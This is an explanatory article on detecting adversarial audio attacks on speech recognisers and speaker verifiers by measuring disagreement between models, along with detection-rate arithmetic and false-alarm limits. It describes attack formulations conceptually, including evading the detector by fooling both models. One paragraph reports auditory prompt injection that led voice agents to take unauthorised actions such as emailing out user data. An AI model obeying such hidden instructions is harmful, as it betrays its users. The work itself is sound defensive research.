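# Detecting adversarial audio by the disagreement between voice models

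## Adversarial audio and the voice systems it attacks

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a speech-processing model give a wrong answer. To a person, the clip still sounds like the original sentence or song, but the model outputs a different sentence or attributes the voice to a different speaker. Researchers call the altered clip an adversarial example and the added signal the perturbation. In an early demonstration, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered ordinary recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open-source speech-to-text program, transcribed each one as whatever phrase they chose.

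An attacker normally computes the perturbation using one model, and the same clip often has much less effect on another. A defender could therefore give the clip to two models and treat a disagreement as a warning. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) lists a detector of this type, which compares the scores of twin speaker models. How well this defence works depends partly on the kind of model under attack. Speech recognisers turn speech into text, while single-label classifiers give a whole clip one label or score, such as a keyword, a speaker or an emotion.

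### How a speech recogniser works

A digital recording is a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 for each second of sound. According to *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, a typical recogniser picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out the high frequencies, and cuts the rest into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. At 16,000 numbers a second, each frame contains 320 numbers.

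The system then boils each frame down to a short list of features. The classic choice is the set of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, which Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, call probably the most popular method. Computing them takes four steps:

1. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in the frame.
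2. A bank of filters groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does, with narrow bands at the bottom and wide ones at the top.
3. The system takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity.
4. A cosine transform rewrites the band energies as a sum of smooth curves. The system keeps the few curves that carry most of the information and discards the rest.

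Engineers designed these steps by hand instead of having the system learn them from data. Abdullah and colleagues point out that this allows a separate kind of attack, which exploits the gap between what the features preserve and what people hear. Such attacks depend less on the particular model, which matters for any defence that relies on two models reacting differently. Some recognisers don't use MFCCs, however, and instead work from the plain frequency spectrum or learn their own features.

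A neural network then turns the features into probabilities. In DeepSpeech, it gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space, and a special blank symbol. A decoder turns these probabilities into text. Suppose the most likely symbols, frame by frame, are "ll-oo-ckk", where the dash is the blank. The decoder merges repeated letters, drops the blanks, and gets "lock". A blank between two identical letters keeps them from merging, so "b-b" becomes "bb". Many frame sequences collapse to the same word, so a good decoder uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable at the end instead of just taking the top symbol in each frame.

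Designs vary a good deal around this outline. Huynh and colleagues describe older recognisers with three separately trained parts, for sounds, pronunciation and word order, and newer "end-to-end" ones that train everything together. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, is end-to-end. It writes its transcript one piece of text at a time, and each choice depends on the pieces before it, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of Whisper's vocabulary as more than 50,000 pieces.

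The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If a recogniser turns "open the door" into "open a door now", it has made one substitution and one insertion in three words, an error rate of 67%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words.

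### Classifiers that give one answer per clip

A single-label classifier shares the early stages, but it has no text to decode. The network's scores lead directly to the answer.

The simplest task for a voice system is keyword spotting, which *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) defines as telling the presence of a keyword from its absence. (The paper also uses the term "adversarial examples", but for near-miss words that help train a spotter, not for attacks.) Emotion recognisers choose from a short list of labels such as anger or sadness.

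Speaker models do either identification or verification. Identification determines which of several known people is talking. Some identification systems must always choose one of those people, while others can answer "none of these". Verification, the kind used to protect accounts, checks whether the speaker is who they claim to be. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes verification in two steps. When a customer enrols, a network converts a recording of their voice into a list of numbers that characterises it, and the system stores the list. When someone later claims to be that customer, the network converts the new recording in the same way, and the system accepts the caller if the similarity between the two lists reaches a fixed threshold.

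A verifier computes a continuous score but outputs only "accept" or "reject". Two verifiers can both accept the same recording even when their scores differ widely, so a detector that compares models must use either the scores or the decisions.

### What makes a clip adversarial

Most attacks in the literature are attempts to solve one optimisation problem. In the notation used here, the attacker looks for the perturbation d that makes this sum as small as possible:

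**‖d‖ + c · L(f(x + d), t)**

Here x is the original recording, d is the perturbation added to it sample by sample, and f(x + d) is the model's output for the altered clip. The attacker's target output is t, which is a sentence for a recogniser or a label for a classifier. The loss L falls as the model's output gets closer to t, and ‖d‖ is the size of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to success relative to stealth. A larger c makes the attack more likely to work but the perturbation easier to hear.

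The formula contains a single model, f. Nothing in it rewards a perturbation for working on any other.

Carlini and Wagner tested an attack of this form on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target phrases for each, and succeeded every time. Longer phrases needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 decibels per extra character. A refined version of the attack produced quieter perturbations, but only by tailoring them to a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame. When the same network used beam search instead, the transcript often moved towards the target without matching it exactly.

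Most papers report how loud a perturbation is as a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels (dB):

**SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the perturbation)**

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation relative to the recording. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 30 dB a thousandth. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 dB, which limits the perturbation to about one five-hundredth of the recording's power, and describe the result as nearly imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB compares the loudest point of the perturbation with that of the recording, so it does not translate into an SNR of 31 dB.

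Neither number is enough to tell whether a listener would notice the perturbation. Attackers can shape it so that louder sounds in the recording cover it, as *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) did against models that clean up noisy speech. Two perturbations with the same SNR can therefore differ a lot in how audible they are.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

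The formula above describes a targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so the attacker drops t and pushes the output away from the correct answer. In Abdullah and colleagues' example, the recorded word is "lock". A targeted attacker might need the recogniser to transcribe it as "open", while an untargeted attacker succeeds with any transcription except "lock".

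Untargeted attacks on speech recognisers can do harm because a ruined transcript is itself damage, for example in a car's voice controls. Nafez and colleagues study them for this reason, though Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting, since a misspelled word does an attacker little good. Other attacks fall between targeted and untargeted. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, try to suppress part of Whisper's transcript by manipulating the marker that ends the text. For a verifier, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks nearly disappears, because the only error it can make with an impostor is to accept them, which is also what the impostor wants.

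Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate how a small change to any point of the recording would change the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the model. The black-box search in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) is a strict example, because it uses only the finished transcripts from Whisper's smallest version, with no probabilities. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only accept or reject, and calls those who also see scores "grey-box", but many other authors count both as black-box.

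A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to query the system repeatedly and learn from its replies, which can be slow and conspicuous. Hwang and colleagues say that FakeBob, an earlier attack on speaker verifiers that relies on returned scores, needs 10,000 queries or more. The other is to compute an adversarial example on a model the attacker has (the source model) and play it to the model the attacker wants to fool (the receiving model). If the example fools both, it has transferred. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found almost no transfer between recognisers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still describes poor transfer as a common limit of existing attacks, but presents an attack that transfers better.

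An adaptive attacker also knows about the detector and designs the perturbation to evade it. Attacks made without that knowledge are a fairly easy test of a detector.

### Where these systems are in use, and what attacks have achieved

Banks including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank already use voice verification in telephone banking, according to Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to March 2026. They also report that Bank of Ireland invested €34 million in 2024 and that its voice identification handles about 11,000 calls a day. These details come largely from press and market reports, because banks seldom publish audits. Speech recognisers run in voice assistants, cars and transcription services. Many organisations build theirs by further training a public model such as Whisper, according to Nafez and colleagues.

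Researchers have demonstrated attacks on most of these types. Nafez and colleagues attacked privately trained recognisers for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) found white-box attacks consistently effective across three datasets. Black-box attacks varied more, but some did better than white-box ones while changing the sound less.

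Attacking a voice system through a loudspeaker is harder than submitting a file, because the room and the microphone distort the perturbation. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) simulated that distortion while building their attacks on speaker verifiers in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, and at least 33.5% still succeeded after playback. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports successful attacks through the air, but people could hear the perturbation as noise.

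Other attacks are easy to confuse with these. Hwang and colleagues generate new speech that a verifier accepts as the victim's, with success rates of up to 91.65% after only 50 queries. They distinguish this from an adversarial attack because the speech need not resemble any existing recording. Cloned voices are also a separate threat, and so far the more serious one in practice, since the large frauds that Kamel and colleagues recount all used clones or deepfakes.

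A newer, related attack targets audio-language models, chatbots that take sound as input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, hijacked 13 such models by hiding instructions in audio, with average success rates of 79% to 96%. They also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions, such as emailing out a user's information. The attack uses techniques from adversarial audio, but the attacker aims to steer an open-ended conversation and controls only part of the input.

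### How to score a detector

A detector gives each clip a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary clips it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every ordinary clip. The invented counts below show one detector at three thresholds, tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 ordinary clips.

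| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Ordinary clips flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| Middle | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| Low | 98 | 300 | 98% | 30% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary clip, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and extending them to the corners of the plot, gives an AUC of about 0.96.

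A detector with an AUC like that may still perform worse in use than the figure suggests. Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for their detector of attacks on speaker verifiers, with an equal error rate of 11.2%. This means that at the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are equal, the detector misses about one attack in nine and flags about one ordinary clip in nine. Attacks are also likely to be far rarer in use than in a test set. If one clip in 10,000 were an attack, the detector in the table, at its middle threshold, would raise about 500 false alarms for every attack that arrived.

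## The argument from disagreement to detection

The system acts on the protected model's answer. A second model, the checking model, receives the same audio, but the system uses its answer only for comparison. Using the checking model as an alarm makes sense only if three premises hold.

1. On ordinary audio, the two models usually give the same answer.
2. On audio that someone has altered to fool the protected model, the checking model gives a different answer.
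3. An attacker who knows about the checking model cannot cheaply make the two agree again.

In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) make this argument for speech recognisers. All recognisers do the same task, so they should agree on unaltered speech, while an attack built to exploit one will probably fail on the others.

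### What goes wrong if a premise is false

If the models often disagree on ordinary audio, the detector raises too many false alarms to be usable, however many attacks it catches. For models that give one label per clip, the false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates on ordinary audio, because they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. It also can't be lower than the difference between the error rates. If the protected model mislabels 3% of ordinary clips and the checking model mislabels 20%, they must disagree on at least 17%. Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that transcribed ordinary speech poorly. With Kaldi as the checking model, their detector's accuracy fell below 80%, compared with more than 98% with better recognisers.

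An attack goes undetected if the checking model also gives the answer the attacker wants. Theory doesn't settle how often this will happen. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, which help with prediction but are easy to disturb, so an attack on those patterns works on all of the models. But *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which attacks do not transfer between two simple types of model. A defender therefore has to measure how often attacks transfer between the two models in use.

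The third premise is the hardest to test. An attacker who has both models can add a second loss term to the attack formula, so that the perturbation has to fool both. The defence then depends on how much more computing time this takes, how much louder the perturbation has to be, and how hard it is to get access to the checking model. Good results against attacks that ignore the detector are not evidence for this premise. More generally, *FeatureLens* (2025), which presents a detector for altered images, cites theoretical work suggesting that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

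### From transfer rate to detection rate

The second premise can be put as an equation. Let f be the protected model, g the checking model and x′ the altered clip. The simplest detector flags the clip when f(x′) and g(x′) are different labels. After a successful targeted attack, f(x′) is the attacker's target t, so the detector flags the clip exactly when g(x′) is anything other than t. The targeted transfer rate is the share of these attacks for which g also answers t. It follows that:

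**detection rate = 1 − targeted transfer rate**

The checking model doesn't have to be right. If the attack confuses it into some third answer, the alarm still goes off.

The transfer rate in this equation covers only clips that have already fooled the protected model. This matters when the attacker cannot access that model and computes the attack on a substitute. Clips that have transferred once, from the substitute to the protected model, are probably more likely than average to transfer again to the checking model. A transfer rate measured over all the attacker's clips would then make the detector look better than it is.

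Two good transcripts of the same sentence often differ by a word or two, so a practical detector for speech recognisers flags a clip only if the transcripts differ by more than some threshold. It misses every attack that transfers exactly, and also any attack for which the checking model's transcript is merely close to t. For such a detector, the equation gives only an upper limit, and the detection rate is at most 1 minus the targeted transfer rate. The detection rate can be far below that limit when the original sentence already resembles the command. If the recording says "turn the alarm on" and the attacker wants "turn the alarm off", the checking model may transcribe the original perfectly, and the two transcripts will still differ by only one word. Zeng and colleagues accept that their method will probably fail in such cases.

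Untargeted attacks need a different calculation, because the attacker has no fixed t. The detector misses an untargeted attack only if both models give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, accordingly sort the second model's answers into three groups: correct, the same mistake as the first model, and a different mistake. Only the same mistake gets past a comparison, so:

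**detection rate = 1 − (share of attacks that also fool g) × (share of those that cause the same mistake)**

Image classifiers show how much the last factor can matter. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed 100 untargeted attacks on VGG-16, a classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels. Of these images, 78 also fooled a second classifier, ResNet-152, but the two models gave the same wrong label to only 15. Comparing labels would have caught the other 85 attacks, even though ResNet-152 labeled only 22 images correctly.

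Liu and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. If the models had picked their wrong labels at random, they would have matched in about one case in a thousand.

Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are fewer labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both made mistakes on altered inputs, the linear classifier gave the network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Another type of classifier did so 54.3% of the time when both it and the network were wrong. In Waseda and colleagues' tests, all with ten labels, most of the attacks that fooled the second model caused it to make the same mistake as the first. Larger perturbations caused more of these shared mistakes without reducing the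 number of different ones, so louder attacks may be harder to catch by comparing models, though a listener is more likely to notice them.

A speaker verifier can only accept or reject a clip, so two verifiers that are both wrong about the same clip must agree. If the detector compares their decisions, its detection rate is the share of attacks that fail to fool the checking model.

### A worked example

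The counts below are invented. A keyword spotter, the protected model, chooses among ten words, and a second spotter checks its output. Both process 1,000 ordinary clips and 100 attacks, 50 targeted and 50 untargeted. All 100 attacks fool the protected model.

| Clips | Protected model's answer | Checking model's answer | Number | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | Correct | 940 | No |
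| Ordinary | Correct | Wrong | 30 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Wrong | Correct | 18 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Wrong | Same wrong word | 8 | No |
| Ordinary | Wrong | Different wrong word | 4 | Yes |
| Targeted attack | Attacker's word | Correct | 36 | Yes |
| Targeted attack | Attacker's word | Another wrong word | 8 | Yes |
| Targeted attack | Attacker's word | Attacker's word | 6 | No |
| Untargeted attack | Wrong | Correct | 20 | Yes |
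| Untargeted attack | Wrong | Different wrong word | 10 | Yes |
| Untargeted attack | Wrong | Same wrong word | 20 | No |

The spotters agree on 948 of the 1,000 ordinary clips. The detector flags the other 52, a false alarm rate of 5.2%. In 22 of those 52 clips the protected model had made a mistake, so the alarm was useful even though there was no attack. The detector did not flag the eight clips on which both spotters gave the same wrong word.

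Six of the 50 targeted attacks transferred to the checking model, so the detection rate for targeted attacks is 88%. Of the 50 untargeted attacks, 30 also fooled the checking model, and 20 of those caused the same mistake in both models. The detection rate for untargeted attacks is therefore 1 − 20/50, or 60%. The rate over all 100 attacks is 74%, but it depends on the mix of targeted and untargeted attacks. The same detector would have scored 88% on a test set of only targeted attacks.

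### Adding more checking models

A defender can add a second checking model and flag a clip if either checking model disagrees with the protected model. A targeted attack then evades detection only if it makes both checking models produce its target output, t.

Suppose two models each have a targeted transfer rate of 12%. If attacks fooled them independently, both would fail on 12% of 12%, or 1.4%, of attacks. If the same attacks fooled both, the miss rate would stay at 12% and the second model would add nothing. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 12%.

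False alarms, meanwhile, accumulate with each added checking model. If two checking models each disagree with the protected model on 5.2% of ordinary clips, the combined rate is between 5.2% and 10.4%. It will usually be below the maximum, because when the protected model is wrong, both checking models tend to disagree with it on the same clip. A defender can also use a less sensitive rule than "flag any disagreement". Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to weigh the similarity scores from all their checking models together, and false alarms fell slightly as they added models.

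### Do independently built systems fail independently?

The hope that multiplying miss rates will bring them close to zero comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The programs all run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two given programs will both fail on one input in a million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the expense largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, but cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

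The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

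The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The paper's test statistic put this result 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, which implies an expected count of about 126. Eight versions failed at once on two of the cases.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Having the same teachers at one university does not explain the shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

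Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The main finding has held up. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that independence cannot be assumed, but also finds clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability somewhat.

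One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. The same can be true of attacks on voice models. Suppose one recording in ten is vulnerable, perhaps because its speech is faint. Attacks made from these recordings transfer to any given checking model half the time, and attacks made from the rest never transfer. Each checking model then has a transfer rate of 5%. If transfers to different models were independent, an attack would fool two of them 0.25% of the time. But attacks made from the vulnerable recordings fool both models a quarter of the time, so the actual rate is 2.5%, ten times higher.

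The comparison with voice models is imperfect in two ways, one favorable to detection and one unfavorable. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same case, even if their outputs differed, and a detector that looks for disagreement would catch some of those failures. But they used random inputs, whereas an attacker searches for inputs on which the models fail together.

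The practical lesson for a defender is to choose checking models built by different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows, in a mathematical model, that diverse development methods lower the chance of simultaneous failure. However, voice models that differ more may also disagree more on ordinary speech.

Some security systems avoid the problem by designing the difference in. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues) runs two copies of a server program whose memory addresses never overlap. An attack that relies on a fixed address can be valid in at most one copy, and the other raises an alarm, even if the attacker knows exactly how both copies work. In effect, this makes the third premise true by construction for that class of attack. Pairing two speech models that happen to differ in design and training data gives no such guarantee.

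### How disagreement differs from voting and from low confidence

N-version programming normally ends in a vote, but a detector doesn't need one. If an attack fools two recognisers out of three, a system that follows the majority carries out the attacker's command, while one that flags any disagreement stops it. A vote does produce an answer, however. When two models disagree, the system can't tell from that alone which is wrong, so it needs a safe fallback.

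Knight and Leveson describe two systems that had a fallback for when their programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. In the railway system around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. When voice models disagree, an assistant could ask the speaker to repeat the command, and a bank could pass the caller to a member of staff. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can still trigger these responses at will. Cox and colleagues accept this risk, and count it as a success if an attack that could have stolen or corrupted data only shuts the service down.

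Using one model and distrusting its answer when its confidence is low would take less computation, but a targeted attack raises the model's probability for the wrong answer, so the attacker has some control over the confidence too. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, show an altered image that a classifier gets wrong with about the same high confidence it had in the right answer for the original. Their detector uses the probabilities from two image classifiers with similar accuracy and different structures. Each attack they tested was computed on one of the two classifiers, and the detector caught at least 91% of the attacks of each of four types. Zeng and colleagues object that an adaptive attacker could make the two sets of probabilities similar, and prefer to compare finished transcripts.

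### Attacks on which every model agrees

Disagreement shows that at least one model has made a mistake, but not that anyone meant harm. Monteiro and colleagues' method also detected images that a classifier had misclassified because of ordinary blur or random noise, with 93% to 98% accuracy. Catching such errors may be useful, but an operator who treats every alarm as an attack will be wrong about many of them.

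The opposite case, in which the recognisers agree on malicious audio, is more serious. Suppose someone records a homeowner saying "open the front door" and plays it back to a voice assistant. Every competent recogniser will transcribe the command correctly, as it will if a cloned voice speaks the command clearly. Speech recognisers don't check who is speaking, or whether a live person is speaking at all, so adding more of them would not help detect these attacks.

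Speaker verifiers do judge who is speaking, but comparing them may not help much either. They all measure how closely a voice resembles the victim's, and a good clone resembles it closely, so any two verifiers that accept the clone make the same mistake for the same reason. This gap is significant because the large voice frauds on record used clones or deepfakes. Closing it requires a different type of check, such as a model trained to recognise synthetic speech or the sound of a loudspeaker.

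An attacker can partly bury a command in music or noise, so that it falls between a plain recording and an imperceptible perturbation. The more features of real speech the command keeps, the more recognisers are likely to transcribe it, and the easier it is for a person to hear. A detector based on disagreement may therefore lead attackers to use commands that people can hear, which helps only if someone is in the room.

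## How often models disagree on ordinary audio

Nearly all the audio a detector processes will be ordinary speech, so whether it is practical to use depends largely on whether the models usually agree on such speech. When models give one label per clip, their accuracy alone sets limits on how often two of them agree.

### The limits that accuracy sets

Let a and b be the shares of ordinary clips that the two models label correctly, so that their error rates are 1 − a and 1 − b. The false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates. It can't be lower than the difference either, because the more accurate model must be right on at least that share of clips while the other is wrong. In terms of agreement:

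**a + b − 1 ≤ agreement rate ≤ 1 − |a − b|**

Two models that are each 95% accurate agree on between 90% and 100% of clips, so a detector that compares their labels has a false alarm rate between 0% and 10%.

Where a pair falls within the limits depends on whether the models err on the same clips. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the error rates are p and q, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

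**share of clips both get wrong = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))**

If the two 95% models err independently, ρ is zero. Both are then wrong on 0.25% of clips and exactly one is wrong on 9.5%, so the false alarm rate is close to the worst case. With ρ at 0.25, the false alarm rate drops to between 7.1% and 8.6%, depending on how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about that size in language models judging written claims, but voice models could differ.

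Shared errors therefore reduce false alarms, but they count against the second premise, since models that get the same ordinary clips wrong may also be vulnerable to the same attacks. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports an extreme case. It compared a speech model with a two-stage system that transcribed the audio and passed the text to a matching language model. When both put a news item in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, and the transcript was usually correct. Such a pair would rarely raise a false alarm, largely because the two systems' errors aren't independent.

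### Comparing sentences

Checking whether two models give identical answers works for a short list of labels, because "stop" and "go" can't be two ways of writing the same thing, but it fails for sentences. If two recognisers write the same word 98% of the time, independently for each word, they will produce identical transcripts of a 15-word sentence only 74% of the time. In practice the figure can be much lower. *Empowering Low-Resource Language ASR via Large-Scale Pseudo Labeling* (2024) kept only recordings that two models transcribed identically, which reduced 28,616 hours of audio to 4,862.

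Many differences between transcripts come from how models write words rather than which words they recognise. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes dictation software, streamed the same recordings to eleven current recognisers in October and November 2026. Where the script had a number in digits, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote it as a word 68% of the time, while two AssemblyAI systems turned about 41% of number words into digits. On Urdu, Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 of 20 clips mostly in the Hindi script, and Zoom's recogniser wrote 19 of the 20 in Latin letters, so two transcripts could share no characters even if both systems recognised the same words.

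A detector should therefore first convert both transcripts to a standard form. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking, removes punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um", writes numbers as digits and standardises spelling. The detector then needs a similarity score and a threshold. One obvious score is the word error rate with one transcript treated as correct, but the result depends on which one. "Lock the door" and "lock the front door" differ by one word, which gives an error rate of 33% if the first is treated as correct and 25% if the second is. To build a podcast dataset, *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) took the larger of the two rates and discarded any clip where it exceeded 10%.

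That threshold would be awkward for voice commands. A single differing word exceeds 10% in any command shorter than ten words, so short commands would have to match exactly. If the threshold let one word in four differ, it would also pass an attack that changes "turn the alarm on" to "turn the alarm off". Dataset builders can be strict because they can discard any audio they doubt. *PersianVox* (2026) used somewhat looser thresholds and still lost 37% of its audio at this step. A voice assistant that rejected a third of what people said to it would be useless.

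Similar limits apply to transcripts. The number of edits (words changed, added or left out) between two transcripts is at most the sum of their word errors and at least the difference. Transcripts from two recognisers with 5% error rates can therefore differ by zero to ten edits per 100 spoken words.

### What makes recognisers differ

Recognisers now make few errors on clear, standard speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports an average error rate of about 4.4% for the top systems, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. But systems with the same average can fail on different audio. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost equal error rates when someone dictated in a quiet room. When the same person whispered, Zoom left out more than a quarter of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe about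 1%. The whispering test had only 16 clips, but the gap persisted across 107 other speakers.

Even two versions of the same recogniser can differ much more on one accent than on another. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recognisers on role-played customer calls in fourteen accents of English. Whisper large-v2 and large-v3 had similar error rates on General American, but large-v2 made nearly three times as many errors as large-v3 on Indian English. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

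| Speech | First recogniser's error rate | Second recogniser's error rate | Edits between transcripts, per 100 spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet dictation, one speaker | Zoom Scribe, 7.4% | GPT-Live-Transcribe, 7.3% | 0.1 to 14.7 |
| Whispered dictation, same speaker | Zoom Scribe, 34.7% | GPT-Live-Transcribe, 8.8% | 25.9 to 43.5 |
| Whispered reading, 107 speakers | Zoom Scribe, 25.0% | GPT-Live-Transcribe, 2.1% | 22.9 to 27.1 |
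| Calls, General American | Whisper large-v2, 11.0% | Whisper large-v3, 9.9% | 1.1 to 20.9 |
| Calls, Indian English | Whisper large-v2, 33.0% | Whisper large-v3, 11.9% | 21.1 to 44.9 |

Background noise raises error rates most when it consists of other voices. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), adding noise as powerful as the speech raised the larger Qwen3-ASR model's error rate only from 4.7% to 7.4%. In Mansoor and colleagues' test with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, high enough that a detector would flag almost all such audio.

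Names make up a small share of words but are often what matters most in a command, as in "call Maria". The systems Mansoor and colleagues tested transcribed between 81% and 93% of name words correctly, so the best and worst must disagree on at least 12% of them. The gaps are larger when a recording mixes languages. The same team joined an English clip to one in another language and set each recogniser to English. Google's Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted Whisper failed to transcribe the other language in at least 86% of recordings, while GPT-Live-Transcribe and two others failed in at most 20%. These spliced clips switch languages more abruptly than people do in natural speech.

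Recognisers also invent text. On ten clips without speech, one hosted version of Whisper wrote something every time, often "Thank you for watching", while OpenAI's streaming version wrote nothing. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented text in recordings of company earnings calls by picking the clips on which seven recognisers disagreed most. Annotators found it in 31% of the transcripts, more than they would have found in randomly chosen clips. All seven recognisers had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "okay" and "thank you", so two recognisers could occasionally invent the same text and agree.

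The same model can give different transcripts of the same audio if two operators set it up differently. Whisper's error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when Mansoor and colleagues first ran the audio through a speech detector that removed whatever it classified as silence. A defender who tests a pair of models in one setup and deploys them in another may get a very different false alarm rate.

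### Who would bear the false alarms

Recognisers have long made more errors on some groups of speakers than on others. In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in 2020. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that the average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and that the gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases.

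Error rates have fallen a lot since then, but the inequality remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared recognisers from 2021 to 2025 and found that performance still dropped more on minority varieties of English than on standard accents. All nine recognisers in Ginjala and colleagues' study made the most errors on Black speakers, although everyone read from the same set of sentences. In Beck and colleagues' calls, the average error rate was 7.1% for General American, 10.1% for African American Vernacular English and 14.8% for Singaporean English. Those averages come from only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, so a few individuals can shift them. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Herron, Richard and colleagues warn that careless comparisons of groups can lead to wrong conclusions.

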